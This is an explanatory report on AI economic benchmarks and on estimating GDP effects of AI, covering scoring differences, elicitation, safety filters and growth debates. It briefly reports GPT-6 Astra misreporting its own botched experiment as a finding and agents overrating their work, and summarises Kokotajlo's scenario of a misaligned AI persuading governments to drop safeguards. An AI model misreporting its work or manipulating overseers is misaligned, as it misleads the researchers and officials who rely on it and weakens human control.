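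### Why scores differ so much between benchmarks

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both the Remote Labor Index (only 4%) and APEX-Agents (only 30%). GPT-5.2 Pro, a model of the same generation, scored 74% on GDPval.

Task length explains less of the differences in scores between benchmarks than one might expect. APEX-Agents tasks are shorter than GDPval's, yet models did much worse on them. The Remote Labor Index has the longest projects, but Brand and Burnham think many of those hours go into fiddly details of multimedia work. For example, a 3D model and animations of earbuds took a freelancer 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30.

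**Visual output** is probably a larger obstacle, since models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety displays three of Fable 5's deliverables and judges that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

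**Context** matters most in APEX-Agents, where the model has to find relevant information among many irrelevant files. In version 1.1, the conventions a model should follow may be in an email or a chat message. The instructions mention these communications, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched them in only about 15% of their runs, compared with 93% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kimi K3 did much better on the runs in which it searched them, so part of its low score came from not searching them.

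**The grading standard** can change a score even when the work is the same. Counting every acceptable file as a success would have roughly doubled GPT-5's score on GDPval. APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index both use stricter standards than that.

**Selection for difficulty** lowers scores on APEX-Agents and GDPx, whose makers wanted tasks that leading models fail. Kan and colleagues found that nearly every model scored exactly zero on GDPx's finance and law tasks at launch. Projects in the Remote Labor Index were not chosen this way, so its low scores result more from the work itself and the grading standard.

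These factors vary together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. An evaluator could isolate the effect of the grading standard by having the same experts grade GDPval files and freelance projects by the same rule.

### Better models and better elicitation

A score can also rise because evaluators get better at running the models. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by about five percentage points just by changing its prompt. That is a useful gain for so little effort, but it is small compared with the improvement between generations of models.

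Elicitation changed much more on the Remote Labor Index. In its first tests, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop they used, so they had to work with less capable programs. One scaffold strongly encouraged them to make videos with Google's Veo, a separate AI model. Veo often garbled written text, so a model could fail because of Veo's mistakes.

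The evaluators then extended the time limit considerably and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. The one-hour limit was therefore probably not the main reason for the low early scores.

The Center for AI Safety went further with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, giving each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when the work needed one. Each model worked in its own company's coding agent, with an added tool for looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

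The researchers noticed that agents tend to overrate their own work, so they added a second agent to review each deliverable as a demanding client would. This critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The researchers found this process especially useful, and it allows a larger budget to produce better work.

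The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% combines better models with better elicitation. The clearest evidence for better models is that Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same scaffold with the same critic. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but few runs of either model reached the limit. The earlier rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could have come from either better models or better elicitation. Running Opus 4.6 again in the new setup would show how much the setup contributed.

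APEX-Agents may also have underestimated models. Its first version gave them 79 tools, many of which only repackaged ordinary programming libraries, and Brand and Burnham suspected that a plain coding agent would have done better.

Employers and evaluators can both use a better scaffold, so gains from elicitation count as real economic progress. But these gains may not continue at the same pace. Epoch AI notes that giving models more time to think usually yields logarithmic gains at best, so each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power again. A trend that includes a one-time increase from one hour to 24 hours is a poor basis for forecasting the next year.

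### Safety filters

Some models score lower on GDPx because their developers' filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, three of its 11 fields. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second leaderboard without those fields. At launch, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity tasks by a clear margin, which they cite as an example of how much filters matter when choosing a model. They also think Google's models led in biology largely because OpenAI's and Anthropic's refused more often.

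GPT-6.2 Astra's score depends on both its filters and the model's own refusals. The filters are weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, but the model itself refuses tasks that the filters used to block.

Kan and colleagues consider either leaderboard defensible. For a customer, a refused task is a failed task, so the full leaderboard is the better guide to economic value. But a refusal reveals very little to a safety evaluator who wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards. Comparing the two November leaderboards doesn't show how much refusals affect scores, because the second one also introduced partial credit in finance and law.

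### Time horizons fail on freelance projects

Once models could complete more than a few freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate their time horizons, as METR does for software. The attempt failed because success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

METR's formula can't produce a meaningful horizon from a flat line. Rearranged to give the 50% horizon *h* from the success rate *p* at length *t*, it becomes:

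h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Suppose Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects of that length. Its horizon then depends almost entirely on β, the steepness of the curve:

β = 1: 2.2 hours
β = 0.5: 24 minutes
β = 0.1: 0.002 seconds

At β = 0, the formula predicts 50% success at every length, which is wrong for a model that succeeds 15.8% of the time. If success rises with length, β is negative, and *h* is the length above which the model usually succeeds.

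Forecasts based on software horizons are therefore unreliable for this kind of work. Under the software curve with β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would complete 1 / (1 + 11.5/16) = 58% of projects of median length. No model tested on the Remote Labor Index has come close to that.

As models improve, they gradually complete longer METR tasks. The flat line also suggests that progress on freelance projects might look different, because success there seems to depend more on whether a model has a particular skill, such as using 3D software well. A model that acquired this skill could start completing short and long 3D projects at about the same time, so its score could jump.

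Length may still matter within each type of work. Suppose models are good at coding and bad at transcribing music, and coding projects usually take longer. Success rates could then fall with length within each type but look flat when the two are combined. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories, about ten in each, which is too few to test this properly. Win rates do fall with length on GDPval, whose tasks are more alike.

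### Saturation

GDPval scores may be nearing their limit, unlike those on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham already considered GDPval the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed in February, when the top score was 74%. Nobody knows what the highest possible score is. If the professional's file is already excellent, graders may see no room for a better one, and they sometimes disagree about which file is better. Scores could therefore stop rising at, say, 90% even if models kept improving.

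Evaluators respond to saturation by replacing old tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, from its general index and added two tests of office work. Its current index includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, which Kan and colleagues already describe as saturated.

Replacing tasks one at a time can hide AI progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a set of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). They dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep dropping tasks that AI can do, the average score could stay the same for years while AI takes over more of the work.

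### Training for a known test

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on tasks like those in the benchmark. Backlist (2026), a site that collects links, reproduces a post in which Mercor reports working with the company Trajectory Labs to apply a training method to APEX-Agents. The pass rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 5% to 25%. The model may have improved at analysts' work in general, or it may have learned what this test rewards. Testing it on unrelated office work would help distinguish the two.

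Mercor has also written new tasks for existing public benchmarks. BrowseComp, for example, asks models to find obscure information on the web:

| Model | Public BrowseComp | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% |

Sonnet 5.5 and the DeepSeek model are less than a point apart on the public tasks and 25 points apart on the extended version. Training for the public test could explain this, but so could saturation, because a harder test would lower every score and separate models bunched near the top. Mercor sells training data and custom tasks, so it benefits if public benchmarks look unreliable. The figures are a good reason to distrust small differences on public tests, but they don't prove that any company trained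 on the answers.

Private tasks offer some protection against gaming. The Remote Labor Index has published only ten of its 240 projects, and Artificial Analysis gave private test sets more weight in September to prevent gaming. GDPval-AA has to rely on public tasks, and it isn't part of the firm's current general index.

### What economic tests add to a general index

Economic tests are expensive to run, and benchmark scores are highly correlated, so a general index might provide much the same information at lower cost. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits the S-curve to many benchmarks at once. It estimates one capability number for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. When Epoch AI first described the method, the index combined existing scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, without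 any new tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is well suited to detecting changes in the pace of AI progress. In simulated data, Epoch AI's method reliably detected a doubling of that pace within two to three months. The ECI was also highly correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizons before those became saturated.

Part of any such correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Scores on two benchmarks would both rise from 2024 to 2026 even if the benchmarks tested unrelated skills. A stricter check would compare models released at about the same time, to see whether those with a higher ECI also do better at paid work.

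The order of the leading models depends on the kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record in math, but on software it trailed 164 to 167. The order of the next pair also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while GDPx puts GPT-6.2 Astra first. For choosing between two such models for legal work, a legal benchmark would be a better guide than either overall ranking.

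Economic tests are more valuable for showing whether a model's work is good enough, which the ECI can't do because its units have no fixed meaning outside the index. In October, Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its own employees. We could have expected similar scores from their near tie on the ECI, but we couldn't have known from it whether Epoch could use the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, and the newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

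Models may have met mostly the easier criteria, so the 65% doesn't mean AI is about two thirds of the way to doing these jobs. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who missed that mistake could have published a false result.

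## From task scores to GDP growth

GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. This score is a percentage of files, so it doesn't measure how much of GDP the model could produce or how much it would raise GDP. To estimate the effect on output, an economist also has to know how much of the economy consists of such work, how much of that work firms hand over to AI, and how much they save on each task.

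### From a win rate to a share of output

GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, or a tenth of a US GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Suppose half of their work resembles the assignments in the test, and firms use the model for 40% of that half. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the failures by hand, a model with GPT-5.2's speed and win rate saves about 35% of the expert's time:

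10% of GDP × 50% similar work × 40% adoption × 35% saving = 0.7% of GDP

The 50% and 40% are invented, and a careful estimate would include other occupations too. But the example shows how a model can score 71% and raise GDP by less than 1%. Raising the win rate to 100% would increase the saving per task to 64% and the total gain to 1.3% of GDP. Doubling adoption would increase the gain slightly more, without any improvement in the model.

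The gain assumes that people use the saved time productively, and it comes only once. After firms have adopted the model, output stays 0.7% higher than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate unless models or adoption keep improving.

### Hulten's theorem

This kind of calculation rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the task's share of total costs times the proportional fall in its cost. For several tasks, the gains add up:

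productivity gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … = Σ sᵢcᵢ

Here sᵢ is task *i*'s share of all costs and cᵢ is the fraction by which the task's cost falls. If drafting contracts makes up 2% of costs and becomes 30% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%.

When contracts become cheaper, firms will draft more of them and rearrange other work. The formula leaves out this response, which is acceptable for small changes because firms that already minimize their costs at competitive prices gain almost nothing extra from a small rearrangement. For large changes, the rearrangement matters a great deal.

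Hulten's original version of the theorem covers industries that buy from one another and weights each industry by its sales divided by GDP. The weights add up to more than 1 because cheaper electricity also lowers the cost of making steel, which in turn lowers the cost of cars. Estimates of AI's effect usually apply the theorem to tasks instead, so each cost counts once.

### Acemoglu's estimate

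The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It covers the next ten years in the United States and has four inputs:

- AI could do or speed up 19.9% of tasks, weighted by wages.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
- AI cuts the labor cost of a task by 27%, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support.
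- Labor accounts for about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks.

19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy's tasks
27% × 53.5% = 14.4% of the cost of each task
4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% higher productivity after ten years

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expects smaller savings where good work depends heavily on context. GDP would rise by more than productivity because firms would also invest more, but *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts Acemoglu's figure for GDP at under 2% over the decade.

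The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs reflect AI from around 2023. The two experiments tested early chatbots and writing aids, whereas the best models now complete software tasks that take a person a working week. Computer vision is also a doubtful guide to the adoption of language models, because it often requires a firm to install cameras and train a specialized system, while an office can buy access to a language model the same day.

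The result changes a lot with the inputs. If firms used AI for all of the 19.9%, productivity would rise by 2.9% over the decade. If the labor saving also doubled to 54%, the gain would be 5.7%, or almost 0.6 points a year.

### Replies and newer estimates

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept Acemoglu's formula but chose different inputs from the same kinds of studies. Their median estimate is about 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's. They also estimated, without using tasks, what AI would add if it matched earlier technological revolutions. The range is from 0.8 points a year, as computers added in America around 2000, to 1.3 points, as electricity added in the 1920s. This second method assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, and much of the debate is about whether it does.

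Three OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, also started from Acemoglu's method. They put the savings on tasks into a model of many industries that trade with one another, so the total depends partly on whether spending moves toward industries where AI helps little. *Miracle or Myth?*, their paper, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to its abstract, which the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces in *奇跡か伝説か?*

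Haskel and Corrado call the general approach "task accounting" and cite estimates from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. The 0.12 is also Acemoglu's result, but for labor productivity, which rises more than total factor productivity because firms buy more equipment per worker. Some of the apparent disagreement in this debate comes only from the difference between these two measures.

Haskel has also estimated AI's effect from investment in software, data and other intangible assets. The abstract of his 2026 talk, published by the research institute MS2Discovery, gives a central estimate of up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. Firms on both continents can buy the same models, so benchmark scores could not explain this threefold gap.

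In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time people saved by using Claude for the tasks in its conversations. The savings ranged from 56% for hardware problems to 90% for health care assistance. Applied to the whole economy, they implied that labor productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster for a decade, which would double the rate since 2019. The calculation left out the time people spend on a task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer, and any future improvements in the models.

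Two months later the company counted failures as well, and the estimate fell by about half. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives the success rates used in the revision. When businesses sent requests to Claude automatically, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person less than an hour and 45% of those that take more than five hours. In ordinary chats, the success rate fell below 50% only for tasks of around 19 hours, probably because users could correct the model along the way. The size of the revision is a good reason to distrust any estimate that counts every attempted task as completed.

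Anthropic also recalculated how much of each occupation Claude can do, weighting the tasks it covers by its success rate and by their importance in the job. Data entry keyers and database architects were among the most affected. An evaluator could do the same with benchmark results, which would be a better first step toward an economic estimate than an average win rate.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Measure |
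|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Total factor productivity |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | 0.3–0.9 points | Total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | about 0.7 points | Productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past revolutions | 0.8–1.3 points | Productivity |
| Haskel, United States | up to 1 point | Labor productivity |
| Anthropic, before counting failures | 1.8 points | Labor productivity |
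| Anthropic, after counting failures | about half as much | Labor productivity |

All of these estimates except those from past revolutions and from investment use some version of the same formula, so they share its omissions. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. The critique suggests that even a mild change, such as more fields making discoveries with computing-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. That figure is speculative, but the formula does omit such discoveries, because Hulten's theorem measures the gain from savings on work that people already do, and a new drug or a better battery isn't a saving on an existing task. Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation would be a reason to expect research to matter less than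 the critique implies.

### Bottlenecks

The formula also becomes unreliable when a task gets much cheaper instead of slightly cheaper. Suppose a consulting firm spends half its budget on writing reports and half on meeting clients, and AI makes the reports ten times cheaper without changing the cost of meetings.

If every project needs one report and one set of meetings, the firm can't replace either with the other. A project that used to cost $100 now costs $5 for the report and $50 for the meetings:

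output per unit of cost: 100 / 55 = 1.8 times as much
reports' share of spending: 5 / 55 = 9%, down from 50%

Even free reports could only double the firm's output, because the $50 of meetings would remain.

At the other extreme of what economists usually assume, the firm keeps spending half its money on each. It then gets ten times as many reports for the same money and the same number of meetings. If more reports can partly make up for fewer meetings, in the way that keeps spending shares constant, output is proportional to the square root of reports times meetings:

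√(10 × 1) = 3.2 times as much

Both cases belong to one family. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between the tasks, the cost of a project relative to its old cost is:

cost = (½ × 0.1^(1−σ) + ½ × 1^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

| σ | How the tasks combine | Output per unit of cost | Reports' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions | 1.8× | 9% |
| 0.5 | Hard to substitute | 2.3× | 24% |
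| 1 | Constant spending shares | 3.2× | 50% |
| 2 | Easy to substitute | 5.5× | 91% |

(The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, so that row uses the limit as σ approaches 1.) If reports had become only 1% cheaper, all four rows would show a gain of about 0.5%, as Hulten's theorem predicts. The rows differ only because the change is large. The same improvement in AI can therefore raise output by 80% or by 450%, depending on σ, which nobody can measure by grading reports.

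Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own estimate, that the tasks AI doesn't speed up could become bottlenecks. Within a job, for example, a sales representative who gets quotations in seconds still has to visit the hospital.

### Why fixed weights go out of date

Suppose AI makes the consultants' reports ten times cheaper a second time. In the fixed-proportions case, the cost of a project falls from $55 to $50.50, or 8%. Multiplying the reports' current 9% weight by the 90% fall in their price gives the same 8%. Using their original 50% weight would wrongly give 45%.

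A benchmark with economic weights has the same problem. Weighting GDPval's scores by the wages in its 44 occupations relies on prices from before AI did much of the work. If models become very good at the best-paid paperwork, its price is likely to fall. A rising weighted score would then increasingly measure success at work that has become cheap. Work that is still expensive, such as meetings, would get too little weight or be missing from the test.

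Weights can also become too small. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, cites work by the economist James Bessen on goods that grew much more abundant. Their share of the economy typically rose at first, as people bought far more of them, and fell later once people had nearly enough. Spending on software may likewise grow for years before it shrinks, if cheaper code leads companies to commission many more programs. An evaluator would do better to update the weights regularly and publish scores by occupation than to guess which way each share will move.

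The gain from automation may also come later than people expect. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study past automation, point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more in the industries they studied.

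On this account, when a model first matches a professional is less important than how fast its costs fall afterward. But this result assumes gradual automation. If a model can suddenly do a task for a few cents, it saves a lot of money immediately, unless the cost of reviewing its work keeps the total close to what a person charges.

### GDP growth as the test

Estimating growth from task scores requires so many assumptions that some people would rather track growth itself. In Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive dismissed AI companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," Nadella said. He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should bring that kind of growth and mainly benefit the industries that use it rather than the companies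 that sell it.

Nadella's threshold varied. In the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025), he later settled on 10% for the developed world, and thought growth may have peaked at that rate during the Industrial Revolution. By standard estimates, Britain grew by only around 2% a year then, so his test is much harder to meet than the comparison suggests.

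Forecasters of advanced AI have also used economic output in their definitions. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo) quotes two examples. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) considers growth of more than 30% a year.

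| Standard | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent decades | about 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella's test | 10% | 7 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's tenfold acceleration | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | over 30% | less than 2.6 years |

Growth this fast has no precedent, but the argument for it draws on economic history as well as high benchmark scores. World growth sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer families stopped having more children. If AI could replace human workers and researchers, a growing economy could again add labor, this time by building chips and robots. Acemoglu's formula leaves out such a loop, which largely explains why one side of the debate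 expects less than 2% growth in ten years while the other considers 30% in one year.

Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so slow adoption doesn't affect the result. But this also means that nobody could read the result from the national accounts, and an evaluator would again have to estimate it from capabilities.

### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

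Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 essay for people trying to forecast dangerous AI. He argues that what matters to them is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could easily come before GDP growth speeds up.

Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return. But the two might require different abilities, and each would come some time after the abilities it requires. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are about equally long.

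Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth could come second. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the many people whose work it does, but a single system could be worth running as the power behind a political faction even at a million dollars a day. Growth also requires new products and factories, and new firms have to displace old ones, whereas an AI system with bad intentions might only have to persuade a government that the people calling for stronger safeguards are too paranoid. Rival powers could also keep their best systems secret, so hardly anyone could buy them.

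His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't really take off until about 1850. Someone watching only world output would have noticed this decisive shift in power about 150 years late.

Kokotajlo accepts that the example has weaknesses. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader cites figures showing that world population growth had doubled by 1700, which suggests that the acceleration had already begun. Kokotajlo also concedes there that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth would speed up in a few places first.

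Christiano was not persuaded. In a later review published with his post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo reports Christiano's main reply that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could then deploy each generation and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appears. Software already reaches customers this quickly, but much of the economy consists of buildings, machines and regulated services, where a new model can't speed up development and deployment nearly as much.

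Events since 2020 support part of Kokotajlo's case. AI models have learned to do days of skilled work, yet US output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in a recent quarter. AI can therefore become much more capable without a matching rise in growth, so ordinary growth figures offer little reassurance to someone worried about danger. This evidence doesn't establish that a point of no return would come before growth catches up. That depends on the AI systems' goals and who controls them.

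### The case for GDP

GDP is a much better test of economic claims than of danger. Suppose a company claims that its AI can do most paid work better and more cheaply than people. If that were true and nothing prevented firms from using the AI, they would have strong reasons to use it, and output would rise. A benchmark can omit a skill that a job depends on, but a firm that lacks this skill can't finish the product, so GDP reflects bottlenecks that evaluators haven't thought of. Government statisticians also calculate GDP by published rules, and no AI company can train a model to raise it without producing something that people buy.

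GDP is a useful guide to well-being, even though the two aren't the same. Trammell, a severe critic of the measure, grants that countries with higher GDP are almost always better places to live, and that the same is true of richer years and centuries within a country.

Trammell also gives the strongest argument that full automation would show up in GDP. If robots can make everything, including more robots, the economy's growth rate equals the share of output invested times the number of robots that one robot can build in a year. With 10% invested and three new robots per robot each year, the economy grows 30% a year, even without new technology. Far higher rates are possible, since some octopuses multiply by 250,000 in a year. Trammell considers this a powerful argument, but he still sees a 50% chance that growth never exceeds about ten times today's rate. Something in fixed supply could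 limit output, or people could shift their spending to new goods whose production grows slowly.

A long stretch of normal growth is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet taken over most of the economy, but poor evidence that it couldn't. A change in growth would also come too late to be a useful warning. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI companies would be a significantly better indicator, because investors try to price what AI will do later.

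### What GDP leaves out

**Free services and unpaid work.** If someone gets free tax advice from a chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200, measured GDP falls by $200, although the person has the same advice and more money. A meal adds more to GDP in a restaurant than at home, so an AI that helps people cook for themselves could also lower GDP. Economists have proposed measures that include some of this missing value. GDP-B uses surveys that ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a free service. Another measure adds the value of unpaid work done at home.

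**Quality.** To calculate real growth, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quantity and quality, and for AI this is unusually hard. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4 times a year. They then adjust for quality. The price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text. Answers also became 2.2 times longer:

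35 / 2.2 = about 16 times as many answers per dollar
16 × 2.4 = about 39 times as much AI output per year

They get growth of over 2,000% a year when they include the training of new models, which improved more slowly. For comparison, statistical agencies treat a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year as extreme.

Even a perfect price index would leave most of this growth out of GDP, because businesses buy much of the AI output as an intermediate input and GDP counts only final goods. Korinek and McKelvey therefore propose a separate "AI GDP" to track the sector. They warn that nobody knows how well benchmark gains translate into economic value. Their measure uses benchmark scores to define quality, so it can't be independent evidence that those scores matter.

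**New goods.** Trammell considers the problems above fixable in principle, but not the next one. Real GDP growth is an average of how fast each good's quantity grows, weighted by its current share of spending:

growth = Σ (share of spending × growth in quantity)

In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. Everyone is better off, because they have just as much food as before and music as well. But once half of spending goes to music, the invention has slowed measured growth to ½ × 5% + ½ × 1% = 3%, and growth keeps falling toward 1% as food gets cheaper.

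Spending moves from food to music here for the same reason it moved from reports to meetings. *What do GDP growth curves really mean?*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that steady growth curves mostly reflect the goods that technology hasn't revolutionized. One commenter imagines a single-dose pill that makes people immortal. After everyone has taken it, sales fall to zero and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. AI could likewise make whole categories of work nearly free, and GDP would increasingly consist of whatever remained scarce.

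**Chip design.** A more ordinary gap already lowers the official figures. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that US growth over the previous year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because GDP omits most of what Nvidia adds by designing AI chips. Nvidia has the chips made abroad and sells them to foreign server makers, who sell the finished servers to American data centers. In Epoch AI's simplified example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the data center pays $50,000:

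| | What GDP should include | What GDP includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the US data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports of the finished chip | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

The chip never crosses the US border on its way to the server maker, so customs officials record no export. Nvidia doesn't sell its designs either, so no sale of intellectual property appears. The Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed to Epoch AI that it lacks the data on such sales. Taiwan's statisticians also correctly exclude Nvidia's contribution, so it is missing even from the sum of all countries' GDP.

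An iPhone doesn't cause the same problem, because Apple adds its markup after the phone enters the United States, or collects it from foreign affiliates as a payment for intellectual property. The gap is large now only because Nvidia has grown so fast. Epoch AI calculates that if Nvidia's profits continued on their present trend, the error would approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. An error that size could hide a doubling of growth from 2% to 4%, although few companies sustain such a trend for long.

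The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates a different gap, in how official data measure investment. It suggests that US GDP would be about 0.4% higher if the data fully captured the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. This is an error in the level of GDP, so it can't be added to Epoch AI's 0.3 points, which are an error in yearly growth.

Nvidia's contribution does appear in gross domestic income, which measures the economy from the income side and should in theory equal GDP. But income figures also have errors, partly because people underreport what they earn, and in early 2026 they were 0.9% below GDP even though they included Nvidia's contribution. Under new international guidelines from 2025, sales like Nvidia's should count as exports. The Bureau took five years to implement the previous revision of the guidelines.

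## Checking scores against use, productivity and revenue

GDP is a poor test of any one benchmark because it has many causes and responds to them late. A model's scores are easier to connect with outcomes closer to the model, namely how much people use it, how long their work takes, and what their firms earn. If GDPval measures something that matters at work, people should soon use a new model more, or finish sooner, in the jobs where its scores improve most. Psychologists say a test has predictive validity if its scores forecast later results outside the test.

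### What a good check needs

An evaluator who wants to know whether GDPval predicts how much time AI saves in different occupations should publish the scores and a forecast of the savings before the savings are measured. Otherwise the evaluator could compare several benchmarks with several outcomes and report only the pair that matched best. Among 20 unrelated pairs, about one will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Someone else should then measure the savings, preferably someone with no stake in the result.

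Scores and use could both be high in programming even if the scores had no value as a forecast. Programmers got good AI tools early, many of them like trying new software, and AI companies train their models heavily on code. Randomly choosing which workers get the better model rules out these explanations, because the two groups then differ on average only in the model they use.

A cheaper check is to compare scores on two tests. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.67 between GDPval scores and scores on synthetic benchmarks for the same occupations (1 would mean identical rankings). The synthetic benchmarks may therefore be useful as a cheaper substitute for GDPval, but both tests could be poor predictors of how well models do paid work.

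### OpenAI's study of business use

OpenAI has compared GDPval with behavior outside the test. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on December 2, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied how businesses use the company's frontier reasoning models, which work on harder problems for longer. They sampled people with ChatGPT Business or Enterprise accounts over a period that included the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) summarizes the data.

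Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests per active user grew 3.5-fold for frontier models and 1.4-fold overall, so frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. This growth alone does little to validate GDPval, because scores on almost any benchmark would also have risen over those seven months.

Mokski and Sarkar's comparison between departments is more informative. They looked at 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales, and asked whether frontier models' share of use grew faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. It did, with a correlation of 0.34:

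share of the variation explained: 0.34² = 12%
95% confidence interval: about −0.14 to 0.69

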